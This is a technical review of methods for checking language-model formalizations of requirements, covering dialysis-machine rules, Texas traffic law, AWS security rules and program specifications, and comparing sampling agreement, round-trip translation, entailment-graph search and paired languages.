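Within five rounds, revision produced an approved answer for 69% of the "satisfiable" cases but only 25% of the ambiguous ones, where the translators had disagreed. For the ambiguous cases, An and colleagues found it more effective to change the policy model, which often lacked a variable or had two with overlapping meanings.

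## Medical-device and traffic rules: repeated and round-trip formalization by one model

Some of the faults in Ryanair's refund policy were in its wording, and voting among translations cannot settle what an unclear sentence means. Disagreement among translations might still help to find such sentences. VeriMed, a system built by Hall and Eiers, formalizes a requirement five times and treats any difference between the formulas as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous. Another system, from Stanford, translates a formula back into English, formalizes that English and checks whether the two formulas match. Both systems compare a model's formulas only with others from the same model, so neither needs a reference formalization.

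### Five samples of each dialysis requirement

A hemodialysis machine pumps a patient's blood through a filter, the dialyzer, where waste passes into a fluid called dialysate. Hall and Eiers took 64 safety requirements for the machine from a published case study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalized each requirement five times, using the same list of variables each time, and an SMT solver compared every pair of formulas. VeriMed flags a requirement if any two of its formulas differ. It therefore applies the unanimity rule, except that a failed vote leads to a change in the requirement.

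One requirement states that the dialysate temperature "must be within 33 to 40°C". Hall and Eiers use it to show how three formulas can differ only at the ends of the range:

| Temperature t | 33 < t < 40 | 33 ≤ t ≤ 40 | 33 < t ≤ 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33°C | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| 36°C | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 40°C | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The solver returns 33°C and 40°C as witnesses. VeriMed passes these to the model, which rewrites the requirement. VeriMed then samples five formulas for the new wording and repeats the process until all five are equivalent. Here the rewritten sentence ends in "33 to 40°C inclusive". The user sees the final wording and can edit it.

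VeriMed flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (19%), and after up to five rounds of rewriting it flagged none. Two of the 12 had a real defect. They require the machine to react at 0.2 mL of air if the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min" and at 0.3 mL if it is "200 to 400 mL/min", so both limits apply at exactly 200 mL/min. A reader could easily overlook this, but the solver found it by comparing samples.

### Disagreement without ambiguity

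Other flags are harder to attribute to the requirement's wording. Under one requirement, the software must "put the machine in bypass", which keeps the dialysate out of the dialyzer, and sound an alarm. The rewritten version is almost identical except that it uses "activate bypass mode". Few engineers would see two meanings in the original. The samples may have differed by chance, or because the variable list has separate entries for bypass mode and for disconnecting the dialyzer. A model has to map "bypass" to one or both of these entries, even if the difference would never occur to the author.

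Some flags may also come from how VeriMed counts formulas. Hall and Eiers list 14 distinct formulas for one requirement although they drew only five samples, probably because they counted separate statements within a sample as separate formulas. If so, a sample that expressed "activate bypass and disconnect the dialyzer" as two statements could have triggered a flag without any difference in meaning.

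In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) call disagreement without ambiguity *inflation*. The opposite error, in which several meanings lead to the same output, is *suppression*. They studied methods that clarify a question in several ways and compare the model's answers to each version. Given one ambiguous and one unambiguous question, these methods scored the ambiguous one higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the clarifications without answering them raised this to 63%.

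Those tests used questions about facts, images and databases. Formulas may be a better guide to ambiguity than answers are, because a formula expresses a reading of the sentence directly, while two readings of a question can have the same answer. But Hall and Eiers report no human judgement of which requirements were ambiguous, so it is unclear how many of the 12 flags were right and how many ambiguous requirements VeriMed missed.

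### Agreement without a single meaning

If the temperature requirement counts as ambiguous, VeriMed missed at least one other ambiguous requirement. It states that the dialysate's conductivity, which indicates its salt content, "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". The same wording leaves the same doubt about the endpoints, but VeriMed flagged the temperature requirement and not this one.

Five samples can easily miss a second reading. If the model writes the less common reading 10% of the time, all five samples show the common one with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. A 95% chance of seeing both requires 29 samples.

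A different check revealed another ambiguity in the conductivity requirement. VeriMed also formalizes the whole set of requirements and looks for any that the others already imply. It reported that the rule for what the machine must do when conductivity leaves its limits was redundant, because the formula for the conductivity requirement does not allow conductivity to leave them. Hall and Eiers suggest that an engineer ask whether one of the two is too strong. The original text limits the "conductivity parameter", which could mean the value that staff set rather than the value that a sensor measures. If so, the formula is too strong, since a fault could push the measured value outside the range, and the other rule is not redundant.

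More samples don't help if the model never produces the intended reading. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, give an example with programs instead of formulas. The task was to delete "repeating" connections in a network, which could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. An example in the task supported the first reading, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote followed the second.

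Tang, Tomov and colleagues' *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) therefore distinguishes a question's ambiguity from the part of that ambiguity a given model can reproduce. The question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films will give the same name every time. On a standard set of such questions, even the strongest model tested could produce substantially fewer right answers than the questions had. A model that doesn't know how dialysis engineers use the word "parameter" could miss a reading in the same way.

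### Rewriting until the samples agree

VeriMed's loop stops when five formulas are equivalent. Any wording with one obvious formalization achieves this, whether or not it means what the author meant. Several of the rewritten requirements differ in substance from the originals:

| Subject | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulant | Pump doses at "the set rate or set volume" | Pump doses at "exactly the set rate" |
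| Backward flow | Volume must not exceed 400 mL | Volume must not exceed 400 mL if the software has detected backward rotation in the initiation phase |
| Blood pump, after staff confirm an empty dialyzer | Cannot be started | Cannot be started or kept running |
| Air limit at exactly 200 mL/min | Both 0.2 mL and 0.3 mL | 0.2 mL |

The first change removes the difficult phrase and, with it, the option of dosing by volume. The second could be dangerous. In the original, the 400 mL limit is a separate sentence, and the natural reading is that it always applies. If a sensor fails and the software never detects that the pump is turning backward, the rewritten requirement allows the pump to deliver 500 mL in the wrong direction, which the original forbids. All five formulas now agree, but they are too weak on the natural reading of the original.

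The change to the blood-pump requirement seems to come from the logic. A formula about a single moment can express that a pump is running but not that it starts. The new wording fits the formula better, but it requires a running pump to stop. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their formulas only approximate requirements about time.

Choosing 0.2 mL is cautious because the machine then reacts to less air. But 0.3 mL would also have passed the solver's check, and the decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the machine. A user could catch any of these changes by comparing the final text closely with the original.

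Jia and colleagues found that making a model's programs agree does little by itself to make them correct. Their system, SpecFix, rewrites programming tasks so that the model's programs agree with each other and with the input-output examples that the task's author supplied. In a test with GPT-4o on 164 tasks, rewriting only for agreement raised the rate of correct programs by 0.9%. Rewriting only to fit the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. One task read "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did both in order, as the author intended, while the other 90% swapped the case of consonants only. Rewriting the task to match the most common reading would have made all the programs agree on the wrong one. SpecFix chose the other reading because it fitted the author's example.

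Hall and Eiers say that VeriMed doesn't directly measure whether a formula is faithful to the requirement's intent. They rely on indirect signs such as agreement, and warn that a formula can pass some of these checks and still miss part of the meaning. The same limit applies to their question-answering test, in which Claude Sonnet answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation and the solver checked the answers against the formulas. Final accuracy was 98.5% with concrete counterexamples as feedback and 55.4% without feedback. But an answer counted as accurate if it followed from the formulas, so if a formula is wrong, this procedure will turn a right answer into a wrong one.

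### The round trip

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, take one formula and test whether it survives translation into English and back:

1. A language model formalizes the rule.
2. In a new call, it translates the formula into English without seeing the rule.
3. In another new call, it formalizes that English without seeing the rule or the first formula.
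4. An SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.
5. If they aren't, a model reads the rule, the back-translation and both formulas, and names the first step that went wrong. The system repairs that step, repeats any later ones and checks again, up to three times.

The test used 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, with a fixed vocabulary for each set. These are the shares of rules whose two formulas were equivalent:

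| Rules and model | No repair | Redo all steps | Repair the diagnosed step | Same, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Diagnosing the faulty step helped Claude, though on the wildlife rules its small lead over redoing everything disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. GPT-5.2 did better by starting over, because it placed the fault in the first step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife ones. This was mostly due to the prompt, in which the researchers instructed the model to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When they asked it to consider all three steps together, the share of first diagnoses that placed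 the fault in step one fell from 84% to 9% on traffic and from 96% to 16% on wildlife. A change this large makes both sets of diagnoses hard to trust. A human reader agreed with the system about the faulty step in seven of 11 failed rules from Claude's runs.

For 26 rules, at least one of the models failed to produce equivalent formulas with any repair method. Some of these rules needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, so the first and third steps used different substitutes. In others, the formula produced from the English version reversed the meaning of an exception.

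### How an error in the first step survives

Take an invented rule: "A driver may pass on the right only if the road is wide enough and the pass is safe." Suppose the first step drops the condition about safety:

- First formula: passes_on_right → wide_enough
- Back-translation: "A driver may pass on the right only if the road is wide enough."
- Second formula: passes_on_right → wide_enough

The formulas are identical, so the rule passes the check, even though the formula is too weak and allows unsafe passing on any wide road. The second and third steps could not have restored the missing condition, because neither had the original rule as input. Amrollahi and colleagues describe this limitation themselves.

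An error in the first step is more likely to go undetected the better the last two steps work. If both were perfect, every formula would come back with its meaning unchanged, even if it was wrong, and no rule would fail. A failure therefore means that the second or third step lost or changed something. It may still point to an error in the first step, for example if the first formula is so odd that the model describes a more sensible one. But a disagreement between two formalizations of the same clear sentence is stronger evidence of error, because at least one of them must be wrong.

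One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful to the rule and three had a minor fault. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Most of the failures in this sample were false alarms. Faults were more common among the failures, but with so few rules the difference could be due to chance.

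Hall and Eiers also ran a round trip, apparently on the dialysis requirements in their original wording. All 64 passed, including the 12 that repeated sampling had flagged. The round trip can't detect an ambiguity that disappeared in the first step. Once the first formula specifies whether 33°C is allowed, the back-translation can state it exactly, and the second formula will match. On a second device, a pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers, 135 of 144 requirements passed at first, and the other nine passed after one repair.

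### Did repair improve the meaning?

Amrollahi and colleagues checked whether meaning had drifted using a separate test that the repair loop never used. They compared each original rule with its back-translation using a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two as contradictory or unrelated.

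After repair, rules that failed the round trip drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, depending on the model and the set of rules. The researchers conclude that equivalence predicts faithfulness but does not guarantee it. However, part of this link may come from the back-translation, because a poor one can make the round trip fail and also look like drift, even if the first formula is right. Rules that are hard to formalize are probably also hard to translate back.

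The effect of repair itself is less encouraging. Adding up the published counts for both models and both sets of rules gives 453 round trips:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent formulas | 258 (57%) | 378 (83%) |
| Drift, all rules | 86 (19.0%) | 80 (17.7%) |
| Drift, rules with equivalent formulas | 39 of 258 (15.1%) | 57 of 378 (15.1%) |

Repair made 120 more pairs of formulas equivalent, but only six fewer rules drifted. One reason is that many repairs did not change the first formula, which is the one an engineer would use. Claude located the fault in the third step in 55% of its traffic diagnoses, and repairing that step changes only the second formula. This is reasonable if the first formula was already right, but the new agreement adds little evidence that it was. The drift check is also crude and has trouble with legal language, so it may have missed some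 improvements.

### Asking the author

Kang and colleagues (2026) propose showing developers the competing readings in English, so that a person decides what the requirement means. Amazon's programming tool Kiro already asks its users such questions. As Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains, the tool samples several formalizations, sorts them into equivalence classes and measures their disagreement by *semantic entropy*:

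H = −Σ p · log p

Here p is the share of samples in a class, and the sum runs over all classes. With natural logarithms and five samples, H is 0 if all agree, 0.50 if they split four to one, 0.67 if they split three to two, and 1.61 if all five differ. If H is below a lower threshold, Kiro accepts the largest class. If H is above an upper threshold, Kiro discards the formalizations, and the requirement needs rewording. If H is between the thresholds, Kiro asks a question based on the difference between the two leading candidates, such as whether "remove the record" means that the record is gone or that it is hidden from users but kept for audits.

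According to Kiro, differences between samples can come from real ambiguity or from "LLM confusion". When the model is confused, asking the user a question does less harm than rewriting the sentence automatically, because the user can keep the sentence as it is. But users can also let a language model answer for them, and then the author no longer makes the choice. Whether Kiro asks a question also depends on its thresholds. If the lower one were above 0.50, Kiro would accept a four-to-one vote without asking.

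When all samples agree, there are no competing readings to show. Shashank's remedy was to have an additional formalizer deliberately interpret the requirement differently. Kiro also generates concrete situations that the formulas allow or forbid, has a language model select the surprising ones, and asks the user whether each result is intended. For the dialysis machine, it could ask whether the pump may deliver 500 mL backward when the software hasn't detected it. An engineer could answer that without reading a formula, and the answer would expose the weak requirement even after a unanimous vote.

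## Cloud security rules: the plurality vote against expert judgement

Kiro asks a requirement's author whether particular situations are acceptable. Acar and Goldweber, who work at AWS, put similar questions to a language model and use the answers to choose among candidate formulas. They compared this method with a plurality vote and had an expert judge the formulas each method selected.

The rules are about cloud infrastructure. An engineer writes a text file, called a template, that lists the servers, storage and permissions a company needs, and AWS's CloudFormation service sets them up. AWS publishes thousands of English rules that templates should obey. Once someone has turned a rule into a formula, a program can check templates against it before anything goes live. Since the program enforces the formula, the formula should above all not be too weak, or templates that break the rule could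 pass.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidates for each rule at a temperature of 1.0. The vocabulary came from AWS's published lists of the fields each resource can have. The prompt also contained a briefing on the resources involved, which a language model had written from the documentation.

### A rule about logging

One rule reads "All methods in Amazon API Gateway stage has logging enabled." API Gateway passes requests from the internet to a company's programs. A method is a type of request, such as GET or PUT, and a stage is a deployed version of the interface. The ten candidates fell into four classes:

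| Candidates | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | If the stage lists any methods, all of them are logged |
| 3 | The stage lists at least one method, and all of them are logged |
| 2 | Weaker than all the others |
| 1 | Weaker than the first two |

The plurality vote picks the first formula, which differs from the second only in allowing the stage's list of methods to be empty. The list holds settings for methods, and a stage can serve methods without settings, so a stage with an empty list may still have activity to log. *Amazon API Gateway controls*, which includes AWS's own code for nearly the same rule, gives an example of a violation in which an interface has GET and PUT methods but its stage has no method settings. The first formula would accept that template.

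The reference formalization was the second formula, and the other seven candidates are all weaker than it. The most popular of the seven is the textbook translation of "all methods are logged", because in logic a statement about every member of an empty list counts as true. That convention may explain why several samples had the same wrong formula.

Even the reference is weaker than AWS's code. If a stage lists only its GET method, with logging on, the reference accepts it, but AWS's code rejects it because it requires an entry that turns on logging for every method. The engineer Takakuni (たかくに, 2025) published a hand-written check for the same control, in Japanese, that also accepts such a stage. People who know the service well can evidently formalize this rule differently.

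Acar and Goldweber also calculated the semantic entropy of the ten candidates, which Kiro uses to measure disagreement. It was 1.85 bits, out of a possible 3.32. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* to estimate how unsure a model is of an answer. They summed the model's probabilities for all wordings of the same meaning, whereas Kiro counts samples, as do Acar and Goldweber. Either way, the entropy depends only on the class sizes, so it would still be 1.85 bits if the single candidate in the smallest class were the right one.

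Sorting into classes also discards information. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that strict classes cannot show that two outputs are related but not equivalent. The four formulas for the logging rule, for example, are closely related because they form a chain from strongest to weakest.

### From stronger to weaker, one question at a time

Acar and Goldweber use this ordering to choose a formula. Formula A is stronger than formula B if B allows everything that A allows and something more. A solver can establish this with the two checks it already makes for equivalence. The result is an *entailment graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each class to every weaker one. The search for a formula to enforce works like this:

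1. Start from the strongest class. If there are several classes with nothing stronger above them, start from each.
2. For a weaker class B, have the solver write down what B allows and the current formula A forbids, which is "B and not A".
3. Give a language model the rule, the briefing, both formulas and this difference, and have it look for a situation in the difference that breaks the rule. Repeat this five times.
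4. If most of the answers find no such situation, move to B. Otherwise, stay at A.
5. Continue until no further move is possible.

For the logging rule, the search starts at "the stage lists at least one method, and all of them are logged". The vote's choice differs only in also allowing a stage that lists no methods, so the model only has to decide whether such a stage obeys the rule. A stage with no methods doesn't obey it, so the search stays at the stronger formula, which is the reference.

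Each step is safe because any situation that B allows is either one that A already allowed or part of the difference. So if A is not too weak and nothing in the difference breaks the rule, B is not too weak either. If the model wrongly objects to a move, the search ends with a formula that may be too strong. Only a wrong approval can make the formula too weak. Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs in Lean.

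A second search runs in the opposite direction, from weak to strong, to find what a customer can safely assume about a service that obeys the rule. When the two searches end at different formulas, the gap between them describes what is still ambiguous. In a worked example, the rule is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", and the right formula depends on the setting:

| Setting | Formula to enforce | What a customer may assume |
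|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network | Certificate and payment token | The same |
| Internal network, no outside regulations | Any valid credential | Any valid credential, on requests that actually arrive |
| Regulated service that needs two layers of security | Certificate, plus either a token or an approved network address | Certificate |

Nothing is ambiguous in the first setting, but in the second, someone still has to decide whether a service obeys the rule if it checks nobody and has not yet received a request. A vote on this fixed set of candidates would choose the same formula in all three settings.

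The safety argument requires a starting formula that is not too weak. In the theory, the search begins with a formula that forbids everything, so it first checks whether the strongest candidate is good enough. Acar and Goldweber's program omits this check and treats the strongest candidate as good enough.

A published exchange with the model shows why questions about differences can't replace this first one. The rule permits a certain network setting only on servers of AWS's Nitro type, in a subnet that supports IPv6. The stronger formula requires the template to name a server type and a subnet, and the subnet to support IPv6. The weaker formula requires only IPv6 support. The model objected to the weaker one in all five answers, and the search kept the stronger one. But in the model's description, the stronger formula accepts any server type, not just Nitro. If that description is complete,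 both formulas are too weak, and a question about the difference between them couldn't reveal the fault they share.

### Twenty rules on which the candidates differed

The main test used 64 rules for 20 kinds of AWS resource. All ten candidates were equivalent for 44 rules and fell into more than one equivalence class for the other 20. To confirm what a rule allows, the researchers deployed templates that obeyed it and others that broke it.

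This evidence is stronger for some rules than for others. If a rule describes settings that AWS refuses to combine, a failed deployment is conclusive. But AWS's *api-gw-execution-logging-enabled* checks stages that already exist, which suggests that a stage without logging deploys normally. For a rule like that, the reference depends on the expert's judgement.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) introduced one of the comparison methods, Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model reads all the candidates in one prompt and picks the most consistent one. This method can compare outputs that have no exact test for equality, but the model doesn't have to count or prove anything. In an example from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a model compared answers to an arithmetic problem step by step, but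 chose among candidate programs without working through them.

These are the results for the 20 rules:

| Method | Matches the reference | Too strong | Too weak | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The vote chose the reference less than half the time, and a quarter of its choices would have let a violation through. The entailment graph matched the reference 18 times to the vote's 8, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. It chose no weak formulas in 20 cases, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

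The vote and Universal Self-Consistency resemble the two parts of Li and colleagues' method for theorem statements, which combined proved equivalence with a score for similarity of meaning. Acar and Goldweber tested the vote and Universal Self-Consistency separately, so their results don't show how well a combination would work.

The experiment in the last row of the table tests whether the graph is needed or whether asking a language model about each formula is enough. The researchers asked the same model whether each candidate, taken alone, guarantees the rule, and kept the weakest candidate that passed. With a model that never made mistakes, both methods would give the same result. This version chose a formula that was too weak five times, as often as the vote did. For three rules, the model's answers were contradictory because it approved a weaker formula and rejected a stronger one that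 implies it.

For six rules it rejected all the candidates, although the reference was among them. This part of the comparison favours the graph, because the program with the graph never checks whether its starting formula is good enough and so can't reject everything. The five weak choices are better evidence that a question about a small difference is easier to answer than one about a whole formula.

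### Forty-four rules on which all ten agreed

Acar and Goldweber publish correctness results only for the other 20 rules, not for the 44 with a single class. They report only that the three selection methods agree on those 44, which has to be true when there is just one class to choose from. They describe deploying templates "for each property", which may include these 44.

This is unfortunate, because the 44 rules could have shown how often ten equivalent candidates are right. A unanimity rule such as the one in AWS's ARc service would accept all 44 and give no answer on the other 20. If the formulas for five of the 44 are too weak, they double the number of weak formulas that the plurality vote chose in the published comparison. If none are too weak, unanimity is excellent evidence that a formula is right for rules of this kind. The published figures are compatible with both possibilities.

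The entailment graph does not help here. All ten candidates fall into one class, so there is no weaker formula to move to, and the program returns the formula they share without querying the model. The version in the theory would ask the model once for each of these rules whether the formula guarantees what the rule requires. The experiment without the graph suggests that the model often answers such questions wrongly, but even a rough check would be more informative about these formulas than the candidates' agreement is.

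An entropy of zero also doesn't prove that the model has only one reading of a rule. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that entropy tends to be too low when calculated from class counts in a small sample. Sampling can miss a second reading, as with VeriMed's five samples. If the model writes that reading 10% of the time, ten samples miss it about 35% of the time. Some of the 44 rules may have a second reading that more samples would have revealed.

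### Ten formalizations from one prompt

For a larger test, Acar and Goldweber made two altered versions of each of the 64 rules, for a total of 192 statements. They obtained valid candidates for 176 statements, and 152 of those had more than one class.

This experiment used a single prompt asking for ten *distinct* formalizations instead of drawing ten separate samples, which changes what the size of a class means. In separate samples, a large class indicates that the model often writes that meaning. A request for ten distinct formulas discourages repetition, so the model may write its most common meaning only once or twice and then produce alternatives, including ones it would otherwise rarely write. A class may also be large because its meaning is easy to express in different ways.

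The candidates also stop being independent, even for a single rule, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Eckhardt and Lee's theory no longer applies, since it assumes that the samples for one requirement are drawn independently.

The share of statements with several classes rose from 31% to 86%. Part of this rise may be because the altered rules were new and the prompts no longer included a briefing. But the class sizes are consistent with the new prompt producing variety for its own sake. In 33 of the 152 cases, two or more classes tied for the largest, and in 14 of those every class was the same size.

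Acar and Goldweber warn that this design puts the vote at a disadvantage, and argue that the vote does worst in ties. Their own counts don't support the second point. They measured how often each method's choice was at least as strong as a formula that the entailment graph had approved. The vote met this standard in 91 of the 119 cases with a single largest class (76%), and therefore in 25 of the 33 ties (also 76%). The equal rates suggest that class size carried little information in this test.

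A varied set of candidates is still more likely to include an unusual reading that turns out to be right, which helps if the selection method doesn't rely on counting. In 20 of the 152 cases, the entailment graph chose a formula from outside the two largest classes. But a system that votes should draw its candidates separately, or its counts will partly reflect the instruction to make them different.

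Over all 152 cases, the vote met the standard 76% of the time and Universal Self-Consistency 78%. These figures are weak evidence that the graph is better, because the standard is derived from the graph, which therefore meets it automatically. The standard also does not penalize formulas for being too strong. Joining all ten candidates with "and" met it in all 152 cases, although the resulting formula could forbid many acceptable templates. Taking the strongest candidate met it in 83% to 91% of cases, depending on how one treats cases with several strongest candidates. The 18 matches with the expert's reference in the smaller test are stronger evidence, since a formula that is much too strong would not have matched.

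### When no candidate is good enough

The researchers checked the graph's 152 choices for errors by having Claude Opus 4.6 review them all and then inspecting the 13 it questioned. In ten of these 13 cases, all the candidates were too weak, so no method of picking one, including a vote, could have succeeded. A unanimity rule would have given no answer in these ten cases or in the other 142.

In the other three cases, a good candidate was available, but the model wrongly approved a move to a weaker one. Two involved a rule requiring a storage setting to be "ENABLED" so that data is encrypted in transit. The model approved a formula that also accepted "enabled", on the grounds that the rule didn't specify capitals. AWS recognizes only "ENABLED", so a template could pass the check and leave the data unencrypted.

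The third was an altered rule about Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs. The rule required a particular setting for code written directly into the template, with the remark "(Node.js and Python only)". The model took this to mean that the rule doesn't apply to other languages, so the chosen formula allowed a template with Java code, which AWS would refuse to deploy. Acar and Goldweber call the model's reading defensible. They expect that giving the model AWS's lists of permitted values would have prevented all three errors, but they haven't tested this.

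Acar and Goldweber count the ten cases without a good candidate as abstentions and conclude that their method was safe on "at least" 149 of the 152 statements. But in each of those cases the program returned a formula that was too weak, because it assumes that its starting formulas are good enough. Counting those ten as failures lowers the total to 139 of 152, or 91%. Both totals are upper limits, since nobody inspected the choices that the reviewing model accepted, and Acar and Goldweber describe that model as too lenient.

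### One model in every role

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions about their differences and reviewed the final choices, so a misreading of a rule could affect all three steps. For example, if the model treats a stage with an empty list of methods as obeying the logging rule, it will tend to write the weak formula, approve the move to it and find nothing wrong with it in the final review.

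In the test with 20 rules, the model answered each of 111 questions five times, and all five answers agreed for about 86% of the questions. Acar and Goldweber caution that this agreement measures consistency, not correctness, and that it is weak evidence even of consistency when one model fills every role.

They therefore checked the approvals with a solver, using the expert's formula for each of the 20 rules as the meaning of the rule. Of the 30 approved moves, 22 were correct, one was wrong, and the solver could not decide the other seven. The wrong one concerned functions that use encryption keys. The model considered one function at a time and overlooked a template with two functions, the second of which broke the rule. This error didn't affect the formula that the search finally chose.

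The seven undecided moves depend on facts that the briefing gave in English but the researchers had not turned into formulas, such as which server types are Nitro-based. The total also combines both directions of search, but only approvals in the search from strong to weak can make an enforced formula too weak. Of those approvals, 15 were correct, one was wrong and six were undecided. With numbers this small, the model's true error rate could be several times higher than one in 16.

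The check also assumes that the expert's formula is right. That formula was one of the model's ten candidates, so it may lack a condition that none of them included. For example, the expert's formula for the logging rule doesn't require logging for every method, and a solver that treats this formula as correct can't detect the omission.

Using a different model to answer the questions would remove only some of this dependence, because that model would read the same English rule, formulas and briefing, and a language model also wrote the briefing.

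## Two purpose-built languages for one program specification

An engineer could have the same model write its formulas in a second language, instead of bringing in a second model, in the hope that it won't make the same mistake in both languages. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried this with descriptions of short programs. For each description, they built two artificial languages and had one model formalize it in both. They accepted a formula only if a solver proved it equivalent to one written in the other language.

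The formulas are program specifications. A precondition defines which inputs are valid, and a postcondition defines how the output must relate to the input. A solver can check a program's outputs against the specification.

### Eight votes for the wrong formula, five for the right one

Task 135 of HumanEval, a public set of Python exercises, is to find the largest index i in a list arr where arr[i] is less than arr[i−1], or return −1 if there is none. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Flash formalized this task 30 times with its reasoning mode on. Eight samples gave the same wrong formula, and only five were correct.

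Call an index a drop if the number there is smaller than the number before it. Write D(r) for "r is a drop" and L(r) for "no drop comes after r", where r is the program's answer. The two formulas amount to this:

- Wrong: r = −1 or (D(r) and L(r))
- Right: (r = −1 or D(r)) and L(r)

The two formulas have the same three parts and differ only in where the brackets go. In the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the only drop is at index 1, so the answer should be 1. The right formula forbids −1 because there is a drop at a later index. The wrong formula allows −1 for every list, so a program that always returned −1 would pass. Dai and colleagues give a more realistic bug, a program that searches backward from the end of the list but stops before it reaches index 1. It returns −1 for this list, which the wrong formula accepts.

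The plurality vote picks the wrong formula here, and drawing more samples is unlikely to help. Suppose the model writes the wrong formula with probability 8/30 and the right one with probability 5/30. The wrong formula's expected lead is then a tenth of the number of samples, while the typical random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of that number. If a coin toss decides ties, the right formula gets more votes than the wrong one with these probabilities:

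| Samples | Expected lead of the wrong formula | Typical variation | Right formula comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3.6 | about 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.5 | about 6% |
| 300 | 30 | 11.3 | about 0.4% |

Like any plurality vote, this one converges on the reading the model produces most often. It is less certain that the wrong formula is that reading, because its lead was only eight to five. If the model wrote both formulas equally often, the wrong one would still get at least eight of 13 votes 29% of the time.

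### How to build a language from wrong formulas

All three parts of the right formula already occur in the wrong one. A vote makes no use of this, because it counts each candidate as a whole. Dai and colleagues reuse the parts:

1. The model writes ten formalizations in ordinary first-order logic. These are the *seeds*, and any of them may be wrong.
2. A program treats each seed as a tree, with an operator such as "or" at the top and the parts it joins on branches below.
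3. The program cuts every tree into fragments in two different ways. Each fragment becomes a construct, a single symbol of a new language, with a hole wherever a cut removed something. One set of cuts produces language A, the other language B.
4. The model formalizes the description ten times using the constructs of A and ten times using those of B.
5. Since each construct merely abbreviates a piece of ordinary logic, a program can expand the results and have a solver look for equivalent pairs across the two languages.

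Here is how two small languages could divide up the wrong formula for task 135, with □ for a hole:

| | Constructs | The wrong formula as a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | "r = −1 or □", "D(r) and □", "L(r)" | A chain of three constructs |
| Language B | "r = −1 or □", "□ and □", "D(r)", "L(r)" | Four constructs, with a fork |

Dai and colleagues call two languages *contrapuntal*, after counterpoint in music, if they are adequate and non-isomorphic. The languages are *adequate* if each can express exactly what the description intends. They are *non-isomorphic* if consistently replacing each symbol in a correct formula from one language never produces a correct formula in the other. If language B were just language A with its constructs renamed, the trees would be identical, and comparing the languages would be no different from voting within one.

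The small languages in the table fail the adequacy condition because Language A can't express the right formula. In Language A, a formula that starts with "r = −1 or" always allows −1, one that starts with "D(r) and" never does, and L(r) alone allows many wrong answers. Language A needs constructs from other seeds. Language B can express the right formula by putting "r = −1 or D(r)" in one hole of "□ and □" and L(r) in the other.

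No program can check either condition directly, because only the user knows the intended meaning. The program therefore uses the seeds in place of that meaning, and requires that both languages can express every seed and that no seed has a tree of the same shape in both. The shape requirement is stricter than necessary, since two trees can have the same shape even if no renaming turns one into the other, but a solver can check it.

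The solver works through the seeds one at a time. It reuses as many existing constructs as it can and then chooses cuts in the rest of the tree. New constructs may combine with old ones to give an earlier seed the same shape in both languages, so the solver rechecks all the earlier seeds after each addition. If it finds a match, it tries other cuts. It never separates a variable from the "for all" or "there exists" that introduces it. Sometimes it finds no suitable pair of languages and gives up on the task.

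### Why a change of language might help

Suppose a model writes the right formula 20% of the time, one wrong formula 30% of the time and another wrong formula 10% of the time, with all its other formulas different. Two samples agree on the right formula with probability 0.2² = 4% and on a wrong one with probability 0.3² + 0.1² = 10%, so only 29% of agreements are right. Suppose that in a second language the two wrong formulas swap frequencies. A sample from each language will agree on a wrong formula with probability 2 · 0.3 · 0.1 = 6%, and 40% of agreements are right. This share rises, although the model is no more accurate, because its most common mistake differs between the languages. Littlewood and Miller made the same argument about programmers who work by different methods.

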